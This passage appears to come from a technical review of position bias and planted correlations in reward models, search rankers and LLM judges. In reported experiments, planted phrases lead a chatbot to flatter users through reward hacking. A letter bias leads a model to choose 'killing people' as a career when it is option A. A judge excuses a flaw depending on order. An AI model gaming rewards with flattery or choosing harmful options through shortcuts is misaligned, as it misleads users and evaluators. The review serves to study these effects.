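The bias toward A also spread to questions unrelated to maths. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27% of the time after training on shuffled answers and 77% after always-A training. For one of the Qwen2.5-3B runs, the corresponding figures were 34% and 82%. Fifty questions are enough to detect changes of this size but not to estimate them precisely.

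Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 42 of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This shows that the training had taught the model to pick the letter A rather than to prefer violence. The test used only one prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose killing in either order.

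To test whether the damage was reversible, the researchers trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled answers. As the table shows, decoupling practically vanished in Qwen2.5-3B, but more than half of it remained in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Recovery on maths did not guarantee recovery elsewhere, so a developer who retested only on maths questions could miss the remaining bias. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the repair, and the model still picked the harmful career in 70% of samples when it was option A.

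*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested planted correlations weaker than 100% in another reinforcement-learning task, by varying how often a superficial cue in the prompt matched the need for a search tool. The models learned to search needlessly on maths problems when the cue matched the need in at least 80% of training examples. At 70% and below, the effect largely disappeared. The simulations by Qiu and colleagues showed a similar threshold, but nobody knows whether the same figure holds for other cues or longer training, so it would be unsafe to assume that a 70% correlation is harmless.

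### Flattering phrases in preference data

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a reward model's training data by adding a stock phrase to one answer in a pair. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added "Yes, you are right" to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of cases and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then used the resulting reward model to train a chatbot. For 92.67% of test prompts, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers.

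That figure overstates the reward model's effect. The chatbot had already learned from the preferred answers, most of which began with the phrase, before the reward model was used. The user in the training prompts also suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was often appropriate. Comparing reward models is more informative. When Wang and colleagues penalised the reward model for giving different scores to answers with and without the phrase, the share fell to 62.64% with one version of the penalty and 19.78% with another.

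A more direct test measures the reward model's accuracy when the phrase is on the wrong answer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They varied the share of the training data that contained the phrase and how often, within that share, the phrase was on the preferred answer. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary reward model, in percent, when the phrase is on the rejected answer, with its accuracy on test pairs without the phrase in brackets.

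| Share of data with the phrase | On preferred answer 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.0 (85.5) | 84.9 (85.7) | 83.1 (85.2) |
| 40% | 88.9 (86.0) | 84.8 (87.0) | 82.6 (84.4) |
| 80% | 90.7 (82.3) | 85.3 (86.3) | 79.7 (86.4) |

Putting the phrase on the rejected answer in the test made the model 3 to 8 points more accurate if the phrase had usually marked the rejected answer in training, and less accurate if it had usually marked the preferred answer. Only the last cell shows a large loss, of 6.7 points. The other losses in that column are about 2 points, no bigger than one of the differences in the 50% column, where the phrase carried no information. Even in the worst case the model was right almost 80% of the time, so it still relied mainly on content.

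Other planted phrases did more damage. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the two additions are independent, only the preferred answer has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 4%. So when only one answer has the phrase, it is the preferred one 94% of the time.

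In the test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase to 30% of all answers regardless of quality. The ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, which was 11.4 points below a model trained on clean data. Always preferring the answer with the phrase would explain most of this gap. Only one answer would contain the phrase in 42% of test pairs, and choosing that answer would be right half the time. If the model matched the clean model's 70.6% on the remaining pairs, its total would be 61.9%. The rest of the gap may exist because the model had also learned less about content, as the theory of slowed learning predicts, but it could also exist because the two models started from different base models.

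*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." at a rate of 0.8 in training and tested at rates from 0.1 to 0.8. The ordinary reward model relied on the phrase so heavily that its worst accuracy was 0.47, about the same as the 0.49 of a model that gave random scores. In a second experiment, on shoe reviews, every positive training review mentioned colour and every negative one mentioned size. The worst accuracy was 0.31, so the model mostly followed the topic instead of the opinion. This reward model was a small network on top of BERT, an older and much weaker language model than the 8-billion-parameter one that Li, Cheng and colleagues used. It was probably less able to detect the quality of an answer, which would make it rely more on an easy phrase.

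A planted shortcut can also work when it appears in very little of the data. Li, Cheng and colleagues started from 71,600 preference pairs and added pairs in which the two answers had identical content but different formatting. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs favouring lists 1.4%. The trained model then chose the bold version in 89.0% of comparisons and the list version in 92.5%, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the planted pairs. Because the answers in each planted pair differed only in formatting, the model could fit these pairs only by learning to reward it. The share of contaminated data is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which also depends on whether content could explain the labels and whether other examples contradict the shortcut.

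### Balanced data as a remedy

These experiments also test the obvious fix of breaking the correlation before training. Balanced training data gave the lowest PSI for every retriever, and the flattering phrase had little effect when it was equally common on preferred and rejected answers. For a model that compares two options, the equivalent is to randomise their order or include every pair in both orders. Both methods take almost no extra work and require no new judgement about which option is better, because swapping the options only swaps the label.

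*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomised the order of responses when training a model judge. The judge's results stayed stable when the researchers flipped the order of responses at test time, while those of another judge, RRM-7B, changed by 46.2 points on one benchmark. The two judges differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation.

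Balancing afterwards is less dependable, as the leftover preference for A shows, and it works only for features somebody thought to balance. For example, if the winning research idea in a pair tends to have the longer description, randomising the order of the two ideas does not remove that pattern.

### From planted to natural correlations

Planting a correlation in the training data and comparing the resulting model with a control shows that the correlation can cause a model to rely on a feature. The experiment does not show how common or how strong such correlations are in real data, because the experimenter chose both. A natural feature such as length may also be harder to separate from quality than a stock phrase, which never improves an answer.

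In the retrieval study, a strong correlation arose without anyone planting it. Yu and colleagues requested queries about the beginning, middle and end of every document, but 70% of those that passed their quality filter concerned the beginning. The share was 46% with the loosest version of the filter and rose each time they made the filter stricter. They noticed because they were studying position, and corrected it by discarding most of the surplus. A team filtering its data the same way for another purpose would have had no particular reason to check.

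## Click logs and randomised rankings

Normal use of search engines and shopping sites creates a correlation between an item's position and its label. Developers train each new ranker on clicks collected under the previous one, and users click more on whatever that ranker placed near the top. A new ranker that treats every click as a sign of relevance learns some of the old ordering along with what users want. Its own ordering then affects the next set of clicks, so an item that reached the top by mistake can stay there.

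### The examination model

The standard model of clicks, mentioned earlier, is a product of two probabilities:

P(click) = P(examined | position) × P(relevant | item, query)

The first factor, called the propensity, depends only on the position, and the second depends only on the item and the query. The table shows how the model can reverse the order of two items.

| Item | Position | Examined | Relevant | Click rate | Click rate ÷ examined |
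|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16% | 0.4 |

A ranker trained on raw clicks puts A first, although B is twice as likely to be relevant. More data would not help, because the click rates would stay at 20% and 16%. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more clicks, while one that corrected for position approached the performance of a ranker trained on complete manual ratings.

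To make the correction, developers need to know that users examine the third position 40% of the time. They can't work this out from B's click rate, because a rate of 16% would fit an examination probability of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.2 equally well.

### Measuring examination with random swaps

Developers can find the missing number by showing the same item in two positions. Suppose the search engine swaps A with the third result in a random half of searches. A is equally relevant in both halves, so its relevance cancels out when we divide the two click rates:

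(A's click rate in position 3) ÷ (A's click rate in position 1) = 8% ÷ 20% = 0.4

The swaps must be random. If the engine moved A down only when A matched the search poorly, A's relevance would differ between the two groups, so it would not cancel. The result is a ratio rather than an absolute probability, which is enough for ranking because multiplying every propensity by the same constant doesn't change the order of the items.

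Joachims and colleagues ran this experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. Before showing each ranking, they swapped the top result with the result at a random rank from 1 to 21. The smallest propensity they estimated was about 0.12, relative to 1 for the top position. They smoothed their estimates by blending them with ordinary click rates, which reflect both position and relevance, so the final figures came only partly from the experiment.

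A site can also shuffle whole rankings. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses hotel searches from Expedia, where about 30% of result lists were in random order. In such lists, hotels are equally good on average at every position, so any consistent decline in clicks down the list comes from position.

Without randomisation, the decline in clicks or citations down a list can be a very misleading estimate of the effect of position. *CITECHOICE* (2026) examined AI search agents, which read a list of documents and choose which to cite. In the observed data, the citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points from the first position to the fifth. In replayed searches with the order changed, placing a document above its competitor raised its citation rate by only 7.9 points. In 56 further pairs, the effect was 0.0 points, plus or minus 5.4. These figures come from different sets of documents,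 so subtracting one from another would not give the exact contribution of relevance.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs. Users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the job in position 16 than the one in position 1. The experiment varied which jobs appeared in the list but did not randomise their order, so the paper treats this difference as descriptive.

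### Weighting clicks by their propensity

Inverse-propensity weighting counts each click 1/*p* times, where *p* is the propensity of the clicked position. In 1,000 searches, A gets 200 clicks that count once each, and B gets 160 clicks that count 2.5 times each. The weighted totals are 200 for A and 400 for B, so B now ranks first.

Joachims and colleagues used these weights to estimate how well any new ranking would do. Their measure was the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, which is lower for a better ranking. The estimate from the log is

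Σ (rank in the new ranking) ÷ (propensity of the old position)

where the sum runs over all clicked results. A relevant result enters the sum with probability *p* and then counts 1/*p* times, so on average it counts exactly once, as if users had examined everything. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, list three assumptions behind the proof: the examination model is true, the propensities are known, and none of them is zero.

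Weighting amplifies noise. At a propensity of 0.12, one click counts more than eight times, so a few accidental clicks can have a large effect. In the simulations, the uncorrected ranker did better than the weighted one when there were few clicks. Clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensities, improved the weighted ranker's results on small datasets. It deliberately overestimates the smallest propensities, which the simulations suggest is safer than underestimating them. Underestimating small propensities could be harmful, whereas overestimating them still gave better results than no correction.

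Joachims and colleagues also tested the method on live traffic. They trained a weighted and an unweighted ranker on 21 days of logs, with about 7,200 clicks, and compared them by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and records which ranker's results users click. The weighted ranker won 95 comparisons against the unweighted one and lost 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's existing ranker by 87 to 48, but that ranker's weights had been set by hand, so it may have been easy to beat. The comparison with the unweighted ranker is better evidence for the correction, because both rankers learned from the same clicks.

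### Position as a model input

Another approach is to include each item's position as an input during training, so that the model can attribute some of the clicks to it. When the model is in use, an item has no position until the model has ranked it, so developers have to enter a default value, such as position 1 for every item.

If the model adds a bonus for each position, the choice of default position doesn't affect the order, because every item gets the same bonus. But if the model also learns interactions, for example that users care more about price further down the page, changing the default can change the order. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *PAL*, warn that different defaults may produce completely different recommendations. Their method models position bias during training but makes predictions without a position. In a three-week live test, its click and conversion rates were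 3% to 35% higher than the baselines'.

Two-tower models use the same idea. One network scores the item from its content and another scores the position. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. Developers then discard the position network and rank by the content score.

Recent gains at LinkedIn are much smaller. Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Isotonic Layer*, first gave the model each item's position but hid it at random during training, so the model would also learn to work without it. None of the six hiding rates they tried produced a significant gain in live tests. They then trained a model with two outputs, only one of which used position and device type, and ranked items by the other. This version produced significant gains of 0.06% to 0.63% on four measures of user activity. The LinkedIn and *PAL* tests used different products, measures and baselines, so the difference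 in gains doesn't show which method is better.

### When a better fit to the log gives a worse ranking

A model can predict logged clicks well by relying on position. *Linear-PAL* (Pawar, 2026) shows that such a model may learn little else. The paper uses 4.2 million records of users and items from the travel site Viator, with the first 35 days for training and the next 10 for testing. The table gives AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. "Relevance AUC" is meant to measure ranking quality with position bias removed.

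| Model | AUC on the log | Relevance AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Position alone | 0.8066 | – |
| Neural network with decision trees | 0.8187 | 0.6736 |
| Linear-PAL | 0.8159 | 0.7626 |

Position alone predicted clicks almost as well as the best model. Linear-PAL is a logistic regression whose inputs include position and combinations of position with other features. When ranking, it sets position to 1 for every item. It was slightly worse than the neural ensemble at predicting logged clicks but much better at ranking items by relevance.

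Pawar also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from relying on rare patterns. A smaller *C* means a stronger penalty. AUC on the log peaked at 0.8168 with *C* = 10⁻², but relevance AUC kept rising as *C* fell to 10⁻⁵. Developers usually choose *C* by accuracy on held-out clicks, which here would have gained them 0.0009 in AUC on the log but given them a worse ranker.

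This result is only suggestive. The paper doesn't clearly define relevance AUC, and its discussion section gives Linear-PAL a score of 0.7346 instead of 0.7626. Pawar chose the linear model's regularisation by its effect on relevance but reports no similar search for the neural models. The paper also has no randomised rankings or live test to confirm that users would prefer the results.

The LinkedIn tests show why a live test matters. The output that ignored position fitted the logs slightly worse than the existing model, by 0.21% for likes and 0.06% for clicks. Cheng and Tao call this a sign of success, because a model without position has to underestimate clicks at the top and overestimate them further down. But the method that hid position at random fitted worse by almost the same amounts, 0.21% and 0.08%, and it brought no significant gain with users. So a worse fit, though consistent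 with successful correction, doesn't show that the correction worked.

### Mixed results on Baidu's search logs

The largest public test of these corrections also had the least encouraging results. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, released logs of 1.2 billion search sessions and expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained rankers on a sample of 1.8 million sessions and tested them against the expert ratings.

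Four methods of estimating propensities all indicated strong position bias, and correcting for it consistently improved click prediction. But the correction did little to improve ranking, as the table shows. DCG@10 adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. The trained models used the same text features but different training losses, which determine the kind of error that training reduces.

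| Training loss | Correction | DCG@10 (higher is better) | Click prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | None | 7.546 | 0.221 |
| Each result separately | Two-tower | 7.639 | 0.213 |
| Each result separately | Inverse-propensity weighting | 7.436 | 0.214 |
| Whole list | None | 7.844 | – |
| Whole list | Inverse-propensity weighting | 7.885 | – |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 | – |
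| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | – |
| No training: BM25 | – | 9.544 | – |
| No training: random order | – | 6.693 | – |

The corrections changed DCG@10 by at most about 0.1, while switching from the first loss to LambdaRank raised it by 0.69. BM25, an old formula based on matching words, beat every model trained on clicks, even those that received the BM25 score as an input.

The corrections had larger but no more consistent effects when the researchers used them to train whole language models. The two-tower method raised DCG@10 from 7.251 to 7.456, while weighting lowered the best model's score from 8.478 to 7.450.

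Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations. Users and experts may disagree about relevance, since a user clicks with a particular purpose in mind and an expert sees only the query. If so, expert ratings are a poor test of whether a correction helps users, and the results don't contradict the live test by Joachims and colleagues, which measured clicks. The test data also differed from the training data. The models learned from results ranked in the top ten, but the experts rated documents drawn from the top 1,000, and only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training data.

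The propensities may also be wrong, because Baidu did not shuffle its results at random. Three of the four estimates relied on documents that appeared at several ranks for the same query, and Hager and colleagues think that unrecorded context probably caused these changes in rank. The fourth compared similar documents at different ranks. If Baidu's ranker moved documents up when they suited the user better, all four estimates could be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

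### When position and relevance are confounded

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when a two-tower model can separate position from relevance. It cannot if every document appears at only one rank, because adding an amount to a rank's score and subtracting it from the scores of the documents there leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. Swapping documents between ranks solves this problem if the swaps connect all the ranks. For example, one document seen at ranks 1 and 2 and another seen at ranks 2 and 3 are enough to compare ranks 1 and 3. Different documents with similar features can also connect ranks, provided that the relevance score changes smoothly with the features.

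Once this condition holds, a good old ranker does no harm as long as the new model can represent users' behaviour correctly. In simulations, such models recovered the true position effects even when the old ranker had sorted results from best to worst. Problems arise when the new model omits something that affected the old ranking.

Suppose the old ranker puts discounted hotels first, but the new model has no information about discounts. The discounted hotels at rank 1 have a relevance of 0.5, and the others at rank 2 have a relevance of 0.25. Users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 2 only 80% of the time, so the click rates are 50% and 20%. The new model attributes the whole difference to position and estimates the propensity of rank 2 as 0.4 instead of 0.8. Inverse-propensity weighting would then count clicks at rank 2 twice as much as it should. Randomly swapping the hotels would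 avoid the error, because a discounted hotel moved to rank 2 would be clicked 40% of the time, and 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8.

Hager and colleagues produced errors of this kind in simulations by hiding 36 of the 136 features from the new model, and also by fitting a linear model to nonlinear behaviour. The errors grew as the old rankings became less random. Giving more weight to documents at ranks where they rarely appeared reduced the old ranker's influence, but only if the log contained some random rankings. This weighting did not remove the errors caused by the model's own limitations.

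Random swaps are therefore valuable, but developers often cannot get approval for them. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) write in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* that companies may schedule live experiments months in advance, and managers may resist using limited traffic for exploration. They instead have a language model score each item's relevance, then compare click rates at different positions among items with the same score. On Viator's grid of results, the estimated propensity rose by about 10% from the third to the fourth item in the second row, an increase that a model assuming a simple decline with rank would miss.

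The method assumes that an item's position gives no further information about its relevance once the language model's score is known. This would fail in the hotel example if the language model had no information about the discounts. To test the assumption, Petrov and colleagues estimated propensities separately for items with high, medium and lower scores, and found almost identical curves. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a hidden advantage equally strong in all three groups would produce the same agreement. A ranker trained with these propensities matched the existing one on the standard measure and gained about 2% on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from lower positions. Live tests were still being planned.

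### When users trust high ranks

Users may also click a poor result because it is at the top and they trust the search engine. Clicks on irrelevant results are harmless for ranking if they are equally likely at every position that users examine, as Joachims and colleagues proved. Trust makes them more likely at the top. Vardasbi and colleagues write the click probability at rank *k* as

P(click) = *α*ₖ P(relevant) + *β*ₖ

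where *β*ₖ is the probability of a click on an irrelevant result. They proved that no inverse-propensity weighting can correct for this when trust varies by rank.

For example, let *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.4 at rank 1, and *α* = 0.32 and *β* = 0.04 at rank 3. An irrelevant item gets clicks 40% of the time at rank 1 and 4% at rank 3, so its clicks at rank 3 would need ten times the weight to make up for its position. A fully relevant item gets clicks 90% of the time at rank 1 and 36% at rank 3, so its clicks at rank 3 would need only 2.5 times the weight, and no single weight for each rank can correct for position in both cases.

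Vardasbi and colleagues propose subtracting *β*ₖ from the click rate and then dividing by *α*ₖ. With the same values, item A from the first example would be clicked 50% of the time at rank 1, and B 16.8% of the time at rank 3. Dividing these rates by the examination probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4 gives 0.50 and 0.42, which wrongly puts A first. Their correction gives (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ 0.50 = 0.2 for A and (0.168 − 0.04) ÷ 0.32 = 0.4 for B, which are the true relevances.

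This correction requires two numbers for each rank, and swapping a single item is not enough to estimate both. The ratio of the item's click rates now depends on its relevance, so developers would need to swap items of differing relevance or estimate the two numbers from a model of user behaviour. In Vardasbi and colleagues' experiments with simulated clicks, the correction came closer to the best possible ranking than inverse-propensity weighting did.

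## Tests that reverse the order of the options

Testing a model judge with the two options in the opposite order takes only one extra call. The same experiment on a live search engine, where the results are swapped, takes days of traffic and requires permission. If one option is better, a judge that changes its verdict after the swap must be wrong in one of the two orders.

### Three kinds of guessing

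When researchers know the right answer to every pair, they can calculate two scores. Per-order accuracy, *a*, is the share of single presentations that the model gets right, with each order counted separately. Both-orders accuracy, *b*, is the share of pairs that it gets right both times. A pair that the model gets right only once adds half as much to *a* as a pair it gets right twice, and adds nothing to *b*. This gives two more quantities:

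- share of pairs right in exactly one order = 2(*a* − *b*)
- share of pairs wrong in both orders = 1 − 2*a* + *b*

The table shows the results for three rules that ignore which option is better.

| Rule | Per order (*a*) | Both orders (*b*) | Right in exactly one order | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first option | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Flip a coin for each presentation | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
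| Pick one item at random and stick to it | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A chance level of 25% for both-orders accuracy assumes that a judge guesses independently each time, so it can make a judge look worse or better than it is. Suppose a judge recognises the better option in 20% of pairs and picks the first option in the rest. It is right in both orders for only 20% of pairs, which is below the 25% chance level, but its accuracy averages 60% across the two orders. Another judge might always choose the longer text. If length is unrelated to quality in these pairs, its choices carry no information about quality, yet it is right in both orders for 50% of pairs and its verdict never changes when the order is reversed.

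### Finding the flawed experiment

Ebadian and colleagues report both scores for Tampered ML, their benchmark of 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. They took experiments from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights. A language model described each experiment as a proposal and then wrote a second version with one flaw, such as tuning a method on the test data. The judge must pick the sounder design. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the flaw typically changes 2% of the text.

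Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the sound design in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 was right for about 66% of pairs in each order, but for only 43% in both. It was therefore right in only one order, depending on the sound design's position, for 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs, and wrong in both orders for the remaining 11%. Other models were less sensitive to order. The share of pairs they got right in only one order was 14% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for Opus 4.7 and 30% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

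The two accuracies alone don't prove position bias. A judge with an independent 66% chance of being right in each order would be right both times in 0.66 × 0.66 = 44% of pairs, almost exactly what Opus 4.6 scored. Better evidence is that when models got only one order right, it was usually the one with the sound design first, whereas random errors would favour neither order.

In these pairs, the models had usually found the flaw when it was in the second design, rather than simply picking the first design and being right by luck. Ebadian and colleagues checked this by having Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind each correct answer with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered in 92% of Opus 4.6's cases and 76% of Haiku 4.5's.

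The audit didn't cover the wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a model that identified a flaw in one order noticed it in the other but excused it. In at least one case, a model called the flawed design's exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the sound design came first, but praised it as a perfect solution when the flawed design came first.

Even on pairs that they judged correctly in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the sound design came second. Both-orders accuracy does not capture this effect, just as accuracy did not capture the distorted probabilities in the earlier example of a model that learned from ordered pairs.

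The 46% probably overstates how often order would affect Opus 4.6 on ordinary pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed items that some of their models had solved in both orders. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 600 of 1,000 pairs, right in only one order on 250 and wrong in both on 150. Order affects 25% of its verdicts. If a filter removes 400 of the 600 pairs it got right in both orders, the same 250 pairs make up 42% of what remains. The filter keeps the benchmark hard enough to distinguish strong models, but the flip rate then depends on which pairs remain as well as on the model.

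Ebadian and colleagues estimate, from a sample that human experts reviewed, that the planted flaw is real and consequential in 86% of pairs. In some of the other pairs, both designs may be equally defensible, so a flip may not be an error.

### Separating noise from tilt

Repeating an identical prompt is the direct way to measure noise. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, did this as part of a study with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. The material came from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They used three measures:

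- **Repetition stability** is how often the judge gives its most common answer when it sees the same prompt several times.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner in both orders.
- **Preference fairness** runs from −1 for a judge that always follows the first position to 1 for one that always follows the second, with 0 for no net tilt.

The formula for preference fairness, a product of several counts and rates, simplifies to *R* − *P*, where *P* is the share of pairs in which the judge favours the first position and *R* is the share in which it favours the second. Position consistency is 1 − *P* − *R*. The table gives results for four of the judges.

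| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the options on 18% of pairs. Its fairness score was only 0.02, so *R* was about 10% and *P* about 8%, and the flips in the two directions almost cancelled out.

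Noise explains some of the flips. The stability test ran each prompt three times, and MT-Bench allowed only two answers, so a stability of 0.96 means that two runs of the same prompt disagree about 8% of the time. Claude-3.5-Sonnet changed its verdict in 18% of swapped pairs, and noise could account for a good part of that. Noise can't explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o almost never changed its answer when a prompt was repeated but changed its answer in 24% of swapped pairs.

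Shi and colleagues also tested four judges on lists of three answers, with each answer appearing once in every position. Compared with pairs, consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The fall is partly due to the stricter test, because random guessing picks the same winner 50% of the time in two orders of a pair but only 11% of the time in three orders of a list.

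According to the same study, judges are more consistent when one answer is much better than the other. This is plausible, but part of the result follows from how the researchers measured quality. They used win rates from the same verdicts and counted every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a candidate consistently wins a share *W* of its comparisons and consistently loses a share *L*, its quality gap is |*W* − *L*|/2. This can never exceed half the position consistency, so a candidate with many inconsistent verdicts must have a small quality gap. An outside measure of quality, such as human ratings, would make a fairer test.

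Many studies report only the net tilt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position was from one half, which equals |*P* − *R*|/2 when each pair appears in both orders. The values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models generally had less tilt. The researchers had predicted that three newer ones would fall below 0.05, but only one did.

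A tilt of 0.192 means that *P* and *R* differ by 38 percentage points, so order decided at least 38% of the verdicts. A tilt of 0.002 guarantees very little, because a judge that flipped a coin for every answer would also score close to zero. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) makes the general point that a model that is insensitive to order has no net tilt, but the converse need not be true.

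### Which position benefits

The favoured position differs between studies. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions, in which four judges chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. If each pair appeared in both orders, the judges chose whichever definition came first both times for at least 31% of the pairs.

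*BayesJudge* (2026) found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries of news articles, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that the middle option can benefit when there are three, and that the order effect changes with the quality of the options.

The layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of a judge's positional bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* varied whether the original article came before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 25.5%. A correction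 based on one prompt layout could therefore make the bias worse with another.

An ordinary reversal can't separate a preference for the first position from the preference for the label "A" described earlier, because the first option is still labelled "A". In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) separated the two by numbering lists of options backwards, so that the first option had the highest number. The models still favoured early options, so their preference depended on position rather than number.

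### Long lists

Lin and colleagues mainly studied how judges perform with many options. Each of their lists contained exactly one right answer among 5 to 160 options, or up to 640 in some tests. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. On questions from HotpotQA, where the task is to find a relevant passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.3% with 5 options and 62.2% with 160. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

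Longer lists contain more plausible wrong answers, so position does not explain all of this decline. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers kept the wrong answers fixed and moved only the right one. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer less often the later it appeared, and the effect was larger in longer lists. With 160 options in the diagnosis task, three smaller models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly.

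Prompt length was not the main cause. Adding as many as 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered average accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points in the diagnosis task and hardly lowered it on HotpotQA. A judge that seems reliable with two or four options may therefore be unreliable when picking the best of a hundred.

### Lists inside the instructions

A judge that scores one text at a time doesn't see the texts in an order, but it may still choose its score from an ordered list, such as a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with ten orders of a five-point rubric, in which each score appeared in each position twice. Across the ten orders, a judge with no positional bias would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts.

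On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

When a prompt asked for separate scores on coherence, fluency and other qualities, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, so shuffling the score descriptions does not remove all positional bias.

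Xu and colleagues then ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once by scores from a fixed rubric order and once by average scores over the ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, because some could come from tied scores. Repeating one order at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic, gives almost the same whole-number score each time, so several candidates can tie for first place. Averaging over different orders breaks these ties.

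### When a test is too easy

Multiple-choice tests offer another way to measure position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and reports the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. This difference cannot be large if the questions are easy. If accuracy averages 98% across the four positions, the lowest must be at least 92%, whereas it could be as low as 20% if the average is 80%.

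In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four models on five subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using every order of the answers. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's basic accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The strongest models all score above this range on standard MMLU, so Tamba interprets a lack of detected bias there as "not measurable, not unbiased".

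Flip rates from different benchmarks are comparable only if the items are similarly difficult for the models. Easy questions hide position bias, and selecting hard ones can exaggerate it, as in Tampered ML.

### Bias or indifference?

Flips are hardest to interpret when neither option is clearly better. In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) announced on the social network X, model judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. In the first release, the median model flipped in 45% of the pairs on which it gave decisive answers, and GPT-5.4 flipped in 66%. On average, the models picked the version they saw first 63% of the time.

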